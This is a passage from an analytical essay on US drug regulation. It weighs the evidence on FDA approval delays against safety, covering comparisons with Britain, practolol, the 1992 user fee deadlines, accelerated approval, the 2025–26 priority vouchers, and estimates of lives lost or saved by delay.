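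The valuation, however, relies on purchases, which are poor evidence of what a treatment is worth to the patient because doctors choose the drugs and insurers often pay for them. Three other economists, McGuire, Nelson and Spavins, objected that some doctors may be too cautious with a new drug at first, so rising sales could reflect doctors learning that it works.

Peltzman concluded that consumers would be better off returning to the situation before 1962, but repealing the law might not have achieved that. Grabowski points out that the FDA already had a lot of discretion and would probably have become stricter after thalidomide anyway. Besides requiring proof that drugs work, the law gave the agency control over human trials. A comparison of the periods before and after 1962 combines the effects of all these changes.

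### Britain as a comparison

If the easy discoveries had run out, every country would have been affected, so comparing the United States with a country that had different rules might show the effect of regulation. The clinical pharmacologist William Wardell chose Britain, which had comparable medical standards and developed many drugs of its own. Before 1963, British companies only had to register a new drug. A committee then began to review safety before sale, but Britain did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. The committee's members were outside experts who served part-time, so their careers did not depend on keeping every bad drug off the market.

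Wardell and Lasagna, in *Regulation and Drug Development* (1975), count 180 new drugs in nine areas of medicine that reached at least one of the two countries between 1962 and 1971:

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs available by the end of 1971 | 159 | 103 |
| Available only in that country | 77 | 21 |
| Available in both countries, but there first | 43 | 25 |
| Average lead for the drugs that came there first | 2.8 years | 2.4 years |

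Another 14 drugs reached both countries in the same year. Britain's net lead averaged about nine months across all 82 drugs that both countries had. The examples that made the drug lag famous are much more dramatic. Wardell, in *More Regulation or Better Therapies?* (1979), notes that the United States was the 41st country to approve lithium for mania, the 51st to approve the tuberculosis drug rifampin and the 106th to approve the antibacterial co-trimoxazole.

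The larger difference was in the drugs that only one country had. The FDA's defenders said that Americans had adequate substitutes. Wardell answered that substitutes are rarely exact. Two drugs that each help half of all patients might together help everyone, if they help different halves. In a survey, British doctors were widely prescribing some of the drugs Americans lacked. Doctors at a leading American teaching hospital hadn't heard of many of these drugs, but generally wanted the ones they knew about.

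Wardell then reviewed the drugs one by one and judged that the United States had lost more than it had gained by its caution. He based this on his informed opinion of each drug, not on measurements of patients' health. Wardell and Lasagna acknowledge that few reliable data existed on how patients fared.

Information about harm was especially patchy. The World Health Organization collected reports of side effects from many countries, but the FDA held the only American copy and could release only the reports the United States had contributed, so Wardell had to rely on British journals, manufacturers and official reports. These sources would probably include harms that British doctors had noticed, but would not include any they had missed.

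### Separating regulation from a general slowdown

Counting drugs in each country doesn't show how much of the American decline would have happened anyway. In 1972, Martin Baily tried to measure this from American data alone, by estimating how new drugs per research dollar depended on regulation and on how many drugs companies had already discovered. With data up to 1969, both seemed to matter. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years, the effect of past discoveries almost vanished, though the effect of regulation remained. Because the results changed so much with five more years of data, this method isn't a reliable way to separate the two causes.

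They used Britain as a control instead. For each country, they divided the number of new drugs that its industry had discovered and introduced at home by the industry's research spending about five years earlier. Counting only home discoveries mattered because American companies also sold many of their drugs in Britain. If the American law held those drugs back, a count of all new drugs in Britain would fall too, and Britain would no longer be a reliable control.

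Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The American decline was greater by a factor of about two, which Grabowski and colleagues attribute to American regulation. Their estimates that allow for trends and longer development times imply that regulation multiplied the research cost of a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3.

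They tried to choose assumptions that would make this figure too low. British rules also became stricter in 1963, and British companies that hoped to sell in America had to think about American requirements. Both probably made the British decline steeper, but the method treats the whole decline as unrelated to regulation. However, the British baseline from before the law is thin, covering only 1960 and 1961. The method also assumes that thalidomide made companies and doctors equally nervous in both countries.

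Britain's efficacy requirement took effect in 1971. From 1966–70 to 1970–74, new drugs per research dollar fell by 58 percent in Britain and 26 percent in the United States. The larger fall in Britain would be expected if such requirements make drugs more expensive to develop. But American companies were also moving more of their research abroad by then, so the comparison doesn't isolate the requirement's effect.

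This is better evidence than Peltzman's that regulation mattered, and it also shows that other factors did too. But the calculation covers only the cost of developing a drug. It doesn't measure how much harm the extra trials prevented, which could have been enough to justify doubling that cost.

### Practolol and the other beta-blockers

Beta-blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure by blocking the effects of adrenaline. In the early 1970s, British doctors could choose among several, while American doctors had only propranolol. The FDA did not approve propranolol for angina, chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart, until 1973, and by 1975 it had still not approved the drug for high blood pressure. American doctors could prescribe it for either condition before approval, but without the manufacturer's instructions and at some legal risk. Large American trials of the newer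 beta-blockers also stopped for a time because the drugs were suspected of causing tumours in one strain of mice.

Practolol was one of the newer ones. Doctors tested it in a controlled trial of 3,038 patients recovering from heart attacks, and those who took it were significantly less likely to die. The trial was meant to include 4,000 patients, but the doctors ended it early because practolol was damaging some people's eyes, skin and abdominal lining. They published the results in September 1975.

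British doctors had first recognised a possible link in 1974. According to Hansard (1978), the record of the British Parliament, most of the suspected reactions to practolol reported to the drug safety committee happened in or before that year, and the tablets came off the market in 1976. A review that July found 14 deaths among patients who had taken the drug, 12 of them with damage to the gut (Hansard, 1976). By November 1977 the committee had about 1,620 reports of suspected reactions, including 25 deaths, though a minister warned that practolol had not necessarily caused every case.

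The FDA's defenders used practolol to argue that the drug lag protected Americans, but Wardell used it to argue the opposite. In 1979, three years after the tablets left the British market, he estimated that practolol "would save at least 10,000 lives a year" in the United States if doctors gave it to heart attack patients in the best possible way. He thought the harm would be small and controllable, and that those patients would gladly accept it. He doesn't explain in the article how he arrived at 10,000.

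If the figure is even roughly right, practolol easily passes the test that Viscusi and Zeckhauser proposed, for heart attack patients who have no alternative. Britain reported 25 deaths, and even many times that number would be few compared with 10,000 lives saved a year. But patients could have had an alternative, because the doctors who ran the trial thought that their findings probably applied to other beta-blockers too. A drug with the same benefit and without the injuries peculiar to practolol would be better. Wardell's stronger example is alprenolol, which Sweden had approved for heart attack patients about three years earlier. At 10,000 deaths a year, that delay would have caused 30,000 American deaths.

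Later evidence supports the claim that beta-blockers saved lives. The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (1997) describes a study of 5,332 elderly Americans who had survived at least 30 days after a heart attack. Those who received beta-blockers were 43 percent less likely to die within two years. This wasn't a randomised trial, so some of the difference may be due to doctors giving the drugs to healthier patients. However, approval didn't ensure that doctors prescribed beta-blockers. Only 21 percent of eligible patients were getting them, long after the drugs had become familiar. If Wardell's figure of 10,000 assumed that every suitable patient would take the drug, the same rate of use would reduce it to about 2,100.

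The benefit also depends on what other treatments are available. Heart attack treatment has improved so much that beta-blockers may no longer help patients without heart failure live longer, according to *Many heart attack patients prescribed beta blockers may not benefit* (The Conversation). *Phased-out heart drug turns out to save lives* (Hildebrandt, 2025) reports newer trials in which the drugs do benefit some of the patients to whom doctors had stopped prescribing them. These findings don't settle what the drugs would have done in 1975, when doctors had far fewer other treatments.

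Critics of the FDA can say that it was slow with a whole class of valuable drugs, and that its worry about mouse tumours had nothing to do with the harm practolol actually caused. The FDA's defenders can say that Americans avoided some terrible injuries. They can add that practolol's benefit after a heart attack was established only after doctors had begun to suspect the harm, so an American regulator could hardly have known about the benefit but not the harm.

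It is less clear that the FDA's caution deserves the credit. The injuries became known through ordinary use in Britain, after most of them had happened, and a longer FDA review of the same trial data might well have missed them. As with thalidomide, Americans benefited because patients elsewhere took the drug first.

Wardell and Lasagna praised Britain for monitoring drugs already on sale more seriously than the United States did. According to *Testing times*, a much more critical article on the practolol disaster, British regulators let drugs onto the market knowing that their safety was uncertain, were reluctant to send out warnings, and then wanted certainty before withdrawing anything. If that is right, they could have kept approving useful drugs early and still prevented some of the injuries by issuing warnings faster.

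Delay can also prevent people from learning. According to Wardell, an FDA reviewer in 1969 blocked a company's trial of whether ordinary aspirin prevents further heart attacks, asking for more animal studies and all the world's literature on aspirin. The company gave up. Five years later, the National Institutes of Health began a $16 million trial of the same question. Unlike a longer trial of a new drug, this delay produced no evidence about whether the treatment worked.

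### How the lag reversed

By 1974 the United States had caught up with Britain in several areas of medicine, though not in drugs for high blood pressure. In an update covering 1962 to early 1979, Wardell still found three to four times as many new drugs available only in Britain as only in the United States.

By the 2000s the positions had changed. Downing and colleagues at Yale compared reviews from 2001 to 2010 by the FDA, the European Medicines Agency and Health Canada. BioCentury's *Study shows FDA faster at reviews than EMA, Health Canada* (2012) gives the results:

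| | FDA | European agency | Health Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time for the first review | 303 days | 366 days | 352 days |
| Median total, including repeat reviews | 322 days | 366 days | 393 days |

Of the drugs that both the United States and Europe approved, 64 percent got American approval first. For drugs approved in both the United States and Canada, the share was 86 percent. The FDA has not slowed much since. Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues found a median review time of 9.9 months, or about 300 days, for drugs approved after the 2012 law.

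The FDA was faster even though it approved a smaller share of applications in the first round. According to RAPS (2012), it approved 62 percent, compared with 96 percent in Europe and 69 percent in Canada. The FDA approved the cancer drug Gleevec in fewer than 80 days, but some of its reviews took nearly four years. The median does not reflect these long reviews because most of the approvals came in the first round. Downing and a co-author, Ross, warn that the three agencies work differently, although they expected the differences to make the FDA look slower.

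The 1962 efficacy requirement was still in force when the United States became the faster country, which is evidence against blaming the original drug lag on that requirement alone. Between the two periods, the FDA changed how it worked, including by using fees to hire more reviewers from 1992, and Britain adopted an efficacy requirement of its own.

The Fraser Institute's *The Case for Mutual Recognition of Drug Approvals* points out that an earlier approval may also just reflect an earlier application. The median total review times in Europe and the United States differed by 44 days. A company that applied in Europe three months after applying in the United States would therefore delay its European approval by about twice that difference. Companies have good reason to apply first in the United States because it is a huge market with high prices.

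Slow review is now a smaller problem in Japan than "drug loss", the term used there when companies sell a medicine in the United States or Europe but never begin developing it for Japan. Many of these companies are small foreign firms with no Japanese office, and regular government price cuts make the market less attractive. Faster review would do little to help patients get these drugs, because no company has submitted them for approval in Japan.

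A gap between two approval dates can show that patients in one country waited longer, but not that a regulator caused the delay or that the wait left them worse off. Establishing those requires knowing when the company applied, how much the drug improved survival, and how many patients would have taken it. For practolol, the trial provided good evidence only about survival.

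## Faster drug reviews and deadlines as natural experiments

The comparisons with Britain also reflected differences between the two countries' laws, companies and doctors. In 1992 Congress changed the rules within one country by giving the FDA money to review drugs faster and deadlines for finishing. Researchers call such a change a natural experiment because it creates groups they can compare, even though nobody designed it as a test. If faster review lets more dangerous drugs through, they should be more common among drugs approved since 1992 than among those approved earlier.

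### The bargain of 1992

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act was a deal between Congress, the FDA, drug companies and patients' groups. Companies would pay fees to fund more reviewers, and the FDA would aim to finish its reviews by set dates. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes the terms. The FDA had six months to review a "priority" drug, meaning one that had no satisfactory alternative or improved significantly on existing treatments. It had twelve months for any other drug, reduced to ten after a further law in 1997. It had to finish 90% of reviews on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars that paid its staff.

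The FDA must make a decision by these dates, but it can reject the drug. Unlike under the 1938 law, a drug stays off the market if the agency misses the date, but missing it puts the agency's budget at risk. The 180-day deadline in the 1962 amendments had evidently put little pressure on the FDA, since the median review in the years before 1992 took more than two years.

Reviews then became much shorter. AHRQ's *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by the federal health research agency, gives an average of 31 months for drugs approved from 1990 to 1992 and under 17 months for those approved from 1996 to 2001. (These averages are higher than the medians for similar periods, because a few very long reviews pull an average up.)

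A faster drug review can involve as much work as a slower one. The FDA's drug centre had 1,041 employees in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005, so more people could read each application. Some of the earlier delay was probably time that applications spent in a queue, when nobody was learning anything about the drugs. Hiring reviewers to clear the queue could therefore speed up approvals with almost no loss of scrutiny.

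User fees helped the FDA approve drugs sooner, but the agency made no matching effort to monitor them once they were on sale. Fees supplied 42.5 percent of its drug centre's budget in 2006, according to the National Academies, and the new staff worked largely on shortening reviews. The National Academies also warned in the same report that limited resources could slow the agency in detecting the risks of new drugs and telling the public about them.

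### Whether shorter reviews missed more harm

The simplest test compares drugs approved before and after the law. In *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings*, Frank and colleagues (2014) tracked withdrawals for safety reasons and new boxed warnings, the most serious kind the FDA puts on a label. According to The Hospitalist, the sample was 748 new drugs approved between 1975 and 2009, of which 114 received at least one boxed warning and 32 left the market. With up to sixteen years of follow-up, the rate of either outcome was 26.7 per 100 drugs approved after the law and 21.2 per 100 approved before it.

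That is five or six more drugs with safety problems in every hundred. Frank and colleagues could not establish that the law caused the difference, and there are other plausible explanations. For example, methods for detecting side effects improved over the period, so the same drug would have been more likely to receive a warning in 2005 than in 1985.

A boxed warning is also an awkward measure of a mistaken approval. A blog post from NCPA, a think tank, objects that a withdrawal suggests the drug should never have been on sale, whereas a warning suggests that it should have been, because the drug stays available. This is a fair point, but withdrawals alone are little help because they happen less than once a year and, as *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* points out, factors other than a drug's safety can influence them.

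Very few of the 32 withdrawn drugs offered a clearly unique benefit when the FDA approved them. Patients would have lost little if the FDA had delayed those drugs longer, but nobody knew in advance which drugs would be withdrawn.

In *The risk we bear*, Olson (2008) measured review speed directly for 310 drugs approved from 1990 to 2001 and counted the serious adverse reactions that doctors and patients reported in each drug's first two years on sale. Olson adjusted for how widely each drug was used, patients' age and severity of illness, the drug's novelty and the lag after its launch abroad. A review ten months shorter was associated with a 12 percent increase in reported serious reactions and an 11 percent increase in reported deaths.

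AHRQ reports 96,751 serious reactions across the 310 drugs, of which 17,797 ended in death. That is about 312 reactions and 57 deaths per drug. Ten months' less review would then mean roughly 37 more reported reactions for an average drug, including about six more deaths. Many reactions go unreported, so the true number could be a good deal higher, but a report shows only that someone suspected the drug. Patients also had the drug ten months sooner, which for a good cancer drug might easily save more than six people. Olson accepts that the added risk has to be weighed against the benefits.

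Once Olson's analysis accounted for review speed, whether the user fees had paid for a review made little difference. This gives little support to the suspicion, common among critics of the fees, that industry money made the FDA lenient.

The other large analysis, by Henry Grabowski, the economist who had questioned Peltzman's estimate, and a colleague, covered drugs introduced in the United States from 1992 to 2002. *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (Grabowski, 2008) reports that drugs that were more novel had more serious adverse events, as did drugs that reached America soon after their first launch abroad. After adjusting for these and other factors, the analysis found no link between review time and adverse events.

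The two studies cover nearly the same drugs and make similar adjustments, but one finds a 12 percent effect and the other finds none. Olson's sample starts two years earlier and so contains more of the very long reviews, which may explain part of the difference. An effect that depends on such small differences between studies is probably not very large.

Grabowski's finding about launches abroad fits the cases of thalidomide and practolol, where Americans learned from harm in other countries. Such learning would make a longer wait look protective even if FDA reviewers did nothing with the extra time.

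More review time can also reveal only so much, because many of the serious events in Grabowski's data were too rare for trials to detect. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has about a 26 percent chance of including at least one case, and a single case is hard to distinguish from chance. A reviewer given another ten months would have the same data. Extra time helps only if the reviewer finds something in the data that a hurried reader would miss, or gets the company to collect more.

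### The rush before a deadline

The 1992 law could have made drugs less safe in two ways. It shortened reviews, and its deadlines might have led the FDA to approve drugs in a hurry just before time ran out, however long the review had been. Carpenter and Grimmer's model predicted mistakes of the second kind.

In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs approved shortly before the FDA's review deadline were more likely to have safety problems than drugs that got more time, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. FDA officials contested the study. In 2012, Carpenter and other co-authors studied the question again with more years of data.

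The 2012 study first asks whether the deadlines changed when the FDA approves drugs, using 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, it estimates how likely the FDA was to approve a drug that it had not approved already. These are the figures for standard drugs, relative to a common baseline:

| Month of review | Before the 1992 law | With a 12-month target | With a 10-month target |
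|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| 14 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Under the twelve-month target, approvals bunched in the twelfth month. When Congress moved the target to ten months, the bunching moved too. A trend in science or in the drugs themselves is unlikely to explain that shift. The pattern is even clearer for priority drugs, which were eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, their approval rate had dropped almost twelvefold. A late review no longer counts towards the year's targets, so the FDA has less reason to hurry.

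The second half of the study covers the later safety records of 337 drugs submitted between 1993 and 2006. It compares drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at any other time. The odds of a new boxed warning were 3.27 times as high for the drugs approved just before a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. (These ratios slightly overstate the difference in probability. If 5 percent of the other drugs got a new warning, odds 3.27 times as high would mean about 15 percent.) Among drugs approved after 1995, those approved in the last two months also had about 70 percent more safety alerts.

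These estimates are large but very imprecise. The standard errors imply a 95 percent range of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. Withdrawals are so rare that moving a few drugs between groups could change the result greatly.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens at the end of the review, when the FDA settles the label's wording and hears from its outside advisers. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, staff complained of too little time for both. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee. A careless label can harm patients even if the drug deserves approval, because doctors rely on it to learn who should not take the drug.

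Carpenter and colleagues also try to estimate how many deaths were associated with the withdrawals, but their figure is hard to believe. In their estimate, each withdrawal was associated with 29,741 more reports of deaths between 1996 and 2006. Olson counted 17,797 deaths for all 310 drugs together, although only in their first two years on sale. Carpenter and colleagues call their figure suggestive and do not use it to attribute deaths to the deadlines.

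*Time Enough for Safety*, a reply by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, disputes the main finding. They say that the data contain "several clear errors" and that the analysis leaves out obvious influences on safety. When they corrected the data and made adjustments they considered plausible, the link between deadlines and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli had also disputed the 2008 study, so the reply is not an independent assessment. But with so few withdrawals, their objection is easy to believe.

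Differences in evidence, rather than rushed reviews, could explain at least part of the link. The group approved "at any other time" includes drugs that the FDA first turned down and approved later, after the company had answered its questions. Those drugs had more evidence behind them, which could account for any better safety record. Carpenter and colleagues matched drugs on several characteristics and also compared the deadline drugs with drugs approved at the same stage of review before 1992. Both checks supported their result, although matching cannot remove differences that nobody recorded.

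The evidence leans slightly towards the last-minute rush having done more harm than shorter reviews. The bunching of approvals at the deadline is well documented and could plausibly cause mistakes, while the effect of speed in general disappears in Grabowski's analysis. However, this literature lacks the test I would most like to see, which is a comparison of drugs approved well before the deadline with drugs approved right at it.

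If short reviews alone caused the problem, the drugs approved earliest should have fared worst. Pooling them with the late approvals hides whether they did.

If reviewers need more months in general, the FDA should slow down all its reviews. If the problems come from the last few weeks before the target date, it could keep the faster pace and let reviewers go past that date when the label isn't ready. The agency began following its target dates less strictly in the spring of 2008.

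### Selling a drug before the proof is complete

Faster review shortens the time the FDA spends reading the evidence. Accelerated approval goes further and lets a company sell a drug before the most important evidence exists. The FDA accepts a surrogate marker as an early indicator of benefit, on the condition that the company continues with trials to confirm it. More than one in ten new drugs since 1992 have come to market this way, according to Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues.

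Suppose, as a made-up example, that a drug has a 60 percent chance of working. If it works, it gives patients 5 units of benefit a month. If it doesn't, its side effects and wasted cost do 4 units of harm a month. Selling it during the confirming trial gains an average of 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 4 = 1.4 units a month, or about 50 over a three-year trial, while waiting for the result gains nothing in that time.

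Now suppose the trial runs late. If the drug works, patients lose nothing, since they already have it. If it doesn't, they keep taking it, so the expected loss is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for each month of delay. An overrun of about 31 months cancels the gain from early sale. Beyond that, patients would have been better off if the FDA had waited for a trial that finished on time. The quality of the indicator matters as much, because if the chance that the drug works is below 44 percent, early sale does more harm than good even when the trial finishes on time.

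The company, however, earns money from the drug while its benefit remains unconfirmed, so if it suspects that the drug will fail, it has little reason to finish the trial. Patients may also be reluctant to join, because they could receive a placebo instead of a drug they can already get.

A regulator therefore needs to enforce the conditions, and the FDA has been lenient about this. The People's Pharmacy, a consumer site, quotes FDA staff who found it "reassuring" that 88 percent of the studies the agency required after approval were on their original schedule in 2015. That figure covers all required studies, not just the trials that confirm accelerated approvals, and a study can be on schedule but still years from producing results. The FDA also admitted that it had never fined a company for failing to follow up.

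The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows the risk of relying on a surrogate marker. According to testimony by Doctors for America, a physicians' advocacy group, the FDA gave the drug accelerated approval based on an unvalidated marker, despite concerns from several experts, including some on its own advisory committee. It is unusual for the FDA to approve a drug despite its advisers' concerns. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, finds that the agency mostly follows its advisers, and that when it departs from their advice, it is usually more cautious than they are.

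Some people who had campaigned for faster access came to regret how little anyone was learning from it. Carpenter and colleagues quote an AIDS activist who complained that activists and regulators, with the best intentions, had released toxic drugs without obtaining rigorous data on whether they worked. Any conditional release carries this risk, and is worthwhile only if the evidence is collected and someone acts on it.

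### The vouchers of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, under then-commissioner Marty Makary, the FDA announced its latest attempt at speed, a pilot of one- to two-month reviews called the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher. To qualify, a drug had to address at least one of five national priorities, which included public health crises and large unmet medical needs but also affordability and moving production to the United States.

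Part of the time saving came from starting early. According to McGovern, companies could send in sections of an application as they finished them and had more contact with staff beforehand. Reviewers then made a recommendation, and a panel from several disciplines discussed it with senior officials. The legal standard for approval was the same as for any other drug. The FDA said when it awarded the first nine vouchers that its scientists could extend a review if they thought it necessary.

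In January 2026 Reuters reported that the agency had delayed two of the reviews. It delayed a drug for a rare blood disorder by two weeks over concerns about the trial data and the drug's potential for abuse. It held a diabetes drug from the French company Sanofi for more than a month after reports of adverse events, including one death. Critics took the delays as proof that the schedule was unrealistic. The delays could equally show that reviewers were willing to miss a target when they saw a problem, which is desirable if the danger lies in rushing to meet a deadline.

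Aaron Kesselheim, a professor at Harvard Medical School, told PBS that reviews of one to two months have no scientific precedent and that the FDA lacks the resources to do them properly. His second point is more serious. The 1992 law made reviews faster by paying for more reviewers, but the vouchers came just after the FDA cut about 3,500 jobs in April 2025, including many in the division that answered safety questions from doctors and the public, according to *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*. A short-staffed agency that hurries some applications may have to spend less time on others.

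Other complaints concerned who got the vouchers. Ten of the 22 went to drugs from companies that had made pricing deals with the White House, according to the consumer group CSPI (2026). That share is hard to judge without knowing how many applicants had made such deals, though it looks bad. In April 2026 President Trump ordered the FDA to give vouchers to suitable psychedelic drugs, and six days later the agency awarded three. Jake Auchincloss, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, said the episode "undermines the credibility of the FDA" (Office of Rep. Jake Auchincloss, 2026). FDA staff had raised similar worries about political influence the previous December, Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *This Week*.

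By November 2026 the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual. The benefit to patients varies a lot by drug. One was the first gene therapy for an inherited form of deafness, and another was a higher dose of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, which was already on sale at lower doses.

The vouchers may not explain every early approval. The pancreatic cancer drug daraxonrasib had a voucher, but its review took about as long as the FDA's existing arrangements usually take for breakthrough cancer drugs. The senior panel vetted neither daraxonrasib nor the cholesterol pill enlicitide, which was still approved at least eight months early. Early contact and attention from reviewers can apparently speed up a review without a special panel. Since Makary left in May, the FDA has awarded no new vouchers, and career scientists have taken back control of the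 timetable for the nine drugs still in the programme.

Nobody will know for years whether the fast reviews missed anything. At the rate Frank and colleagues found for drugs approved after 1992, about three of any twelve new drugs would receive a boxed warning or leave the market within sixteen years, with or without a voucher. Half of all boxed warnings come after a drug has been on sale for twelve years. If the vouchers doubled the risk, about six drugs would have these problems instead of three, mostly in the late 2030s, and chance alone could produce that difference.

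The health department has since tried to shorten drug research, which takes longer than review. In July 2026 it published Operation Trialblazer, a plan to speed up early research by modernising rules, using data better and helping more patients take part in trials. Francisco Beca, the chief medical officer of a company that uses AI in clinical trials, called the plan a step in the right direction but said that companies often design their trials badly (Bilodeau, 2026, *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays*). Faster FDA reviews do not recover the years wasted on a badly designed trial.

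## Calculations of what delay costs and prevents

Counts of warnings and withdrawals measure only the harm from drugs that reached the market. To judge whether a delay was worthwhile, an analyst also has to estimate what patients lost by waiting and express that loss and the harm in the same unit, usually lives or dollars. The results range from thousands of lives a decade to $10 trillion for a single year. Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened without the delay.

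### Lives per decade

Peltzman valued drugs by what people paid for them. In *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985), Gieringer objected that worthless patent medicines had often sold very well, and he counted deaths instead.

He asked doctors and pharmacologists how much of the fall in American death rates from eleven diseases between 1950 and 1977 was due to new drugs. He estimated that the drugs had lowered the death rate by 50 to 102 deaths a year per 100,000 people, an average improvement of about 1.9 to 3.8 deaths per 100,000 each year over the 27 years. If every drug had arrived a year later, the death rate would always have been one year's improvement behind. In a country of 200 million people, this means 37,000 to 76,000 extra deaths per decade.

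Reported averages for FDA review of important drugs ranged from 8 to 19 months at the time. Scaling the deaths to those delays gives Gieringer's range of 21,000 to 120,000 lives per decade. (The low end leaves out tuberculosis, because the main drugs for it appeared before 1950.)

To estimate how much harm strict regulation prevents, Gieringer listed drug disasters from 1950 to 1980 that had killed or disabled about 100 people or more. Together they caused about 5,100 deaths and 18,000 disabling injuries worldwide. If Americans had suffered at the same rate as people in other developed countries, the United States would have had another 1,000 deaths and 8,000 injuries. He estimated that strict regulation prevented 5,000 casualties per decade, or 10,000 in the worst case. Most of these casualties are injuries, so comparing only deaths would make delay look even worse.

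Gieringer's most doubtful assumption is that approving a drug earlier would bring all of its benefits earlier. About three-quarters of the prevented deaths in his estimate are from high blood pressure and strokes. Drugs for high blood pressure came into use in the 1950s, but in the early 1960s only 12 percent of people with the condition had it under control. The share rose to 45 percent or more after a public education campaign in the early 1970s. Approving the drugs a year earlier would not have brought that campaign forward. Gieringer accepts this point, although he thinks the FDA made matters worse by approving the drugs only for severe cases. Most of the drugs behind his figures also reached the market before 1962, while reviews were still short. His estimate is therefore a projection of how many deaths delay would cause if later drugs were equally good, not a count of deaths it had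 already caused.

He also uses different baselines, measuring the cost of delay against having no review and the harm avoided against other developed countries, many of which had regulators. A government study he cites found that approval was 6 to 18 months faster in four out of five foreign countries. Using that gap to calculate the cost gives 16,000 to 114,000 lives lost, still well above the 5,000 casualties avoided. If only a quarter of the benefit depended on the approval date, the range would be 4,000 to about 28,000, and its low end would be below that 5,000. In the 2000s, the FDA was usually faster than the European agency, so the same comparison with Europe would show no loss from American delay.

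Gieringer's best-known estimate depends heavily on the date from which the delay is counted. In 1981 the FDA approved the beta-blocker timolol for preventing second heart attacks, seven months after a trial showed that it worked. The FDA's own figures implied that the drug could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year, so a seven-month delay would have led to up to 5,800 deaths. Wardell thought there had been good evidence for beta-blockers since 1974. Counting from then, Gieringer gets 45,000 to 70,000 deaths, about twelve times as many. But propranolol was already on sale, and doctors could prescribe it for the same purpose. And if timolol had been used at only the 21 percent rate that weakened Wardell's practolol estimate, the 5,800 deaths would fall to about 1,200.

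### Life-years under the user fee law

The 1992 law used company fees to pay for faster reviews. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) used drug sales, review times and withdrawal dates to estimate the value of the extra speed. It estimated that companies gained $7–11 billion and consumers $7–20 billion, a total of $14–31 billion, equivalent to saving 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. It put the loss from dangerous drugs at no more than about 56,000 life-years, even assuming that the law caused every safety withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

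The life-years gained are the dollar gains divided by $100,000, not a count based on patients who lived longer, so between a third and a half of them are company profits. Duke Today's *In Drug Development, Speed Matters* (2026) reports research by the economist David Ridley, who found that reaching the market four months early can earn a company hundreds of millions of extra dollars. Some of that money may come from patients who would otherwise have bought a rival's drug, in which case it is a poor measure of any gain in their health.

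The comparison also depends on valuing a life-year at $100,000. An earlier version by Philipson and Sun puts the maximum safety cost at $5.6–16.6 billion, which is consistent with 56,000 life-years valued at roughly $100,000 to $300,000 each. Dividing the gains by $300,000 as well gives 47,000 to 103,000 life-years, a range that includes the maximum loss of 56,000.

An even larger problem concerns Vioxx, an arthritis drug that Merck sold from 1999 until 2004, when it withdrew the drug because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues used voluntary reports to the FDA to count 1,349 deaths, but doctors have little reason to report a heart attack as a side effect, since so many patients have them anyway. In a 2005 *Lancet* paper, Graham and colleagues compared Vioxx users with people taking similar painkillers in a Californian health plan. They estimated that Vioxx had caused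 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks in the United States. If 44 percent were fatal, the lower figure means about 38,700 deaths. Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, objected that these were not real deaths but the output of a mathematical model. Almost every number in this debate, including the estimated gains from faster approval, also comes from a model.

At 16.2 years of life lost per death, which is the figure Philipson and colleagues use, Vioxx alone cost 627,000 life-years. How much of this to blame on the user fee law depends on what would have happened under slower review:

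| Assumption about the law and Vioxx | Life-years gained from speed | Life-years lost |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate, for all withdrawn drugs | 140,000–310,000 | At most 56,000 |
| Slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market for good | 140,000–310,000 | 627,000 from Vioxx |
| Vioxx would have arrived a year later and left on the same date | 140,000–310,000 | About 125,000 from Vioxx |
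| Vioxx would have arrived and left a year later | 140,000–310,000 | None from Vioxx |

The third row assumes that sales were even over the five years. None of these rows is certain, but the second is the least likely, because a longer review of the same application might not have led to a rejection. The choice between the last two depends on how people discovered the harm. If the evidence came from a trial that would have ended in 2004 anyway, a later launch would have spared a year's worth of patients. If it came from patients' experience with the drug, a later launch would have delayed the discovery too. Gans's model calls the first case lab learning and the second learning by doing, and the distinction determines whether the estimate of life-years lost to the law's single worst drug is 125,000 or zero.

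### The vaccines of 2020

For most drugs, nobody knows exactly what patients would have gained from earlier approval. The gain is easier to estimate for a pandemic vaccine, because the disease it prevents and what people are giving up to avoid infection are obvious. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) estimates what another six months without Covid vaccines would have cost the United States.

His simpler calculation counts only deaths. About 500,000 Americans a year were dying of Covid, and he assumes vaccines would prevent 90 percent of those deaths. He values each death at $2.1 million, much less than the $9.8 million he uses for an average American, because people who died of Covid were mostly old or ill and had fewer healthy years left. Half a year of delay costs 0.5 × 500,000 × 0.9 × $2.1 million, or about $0.47 trillion.

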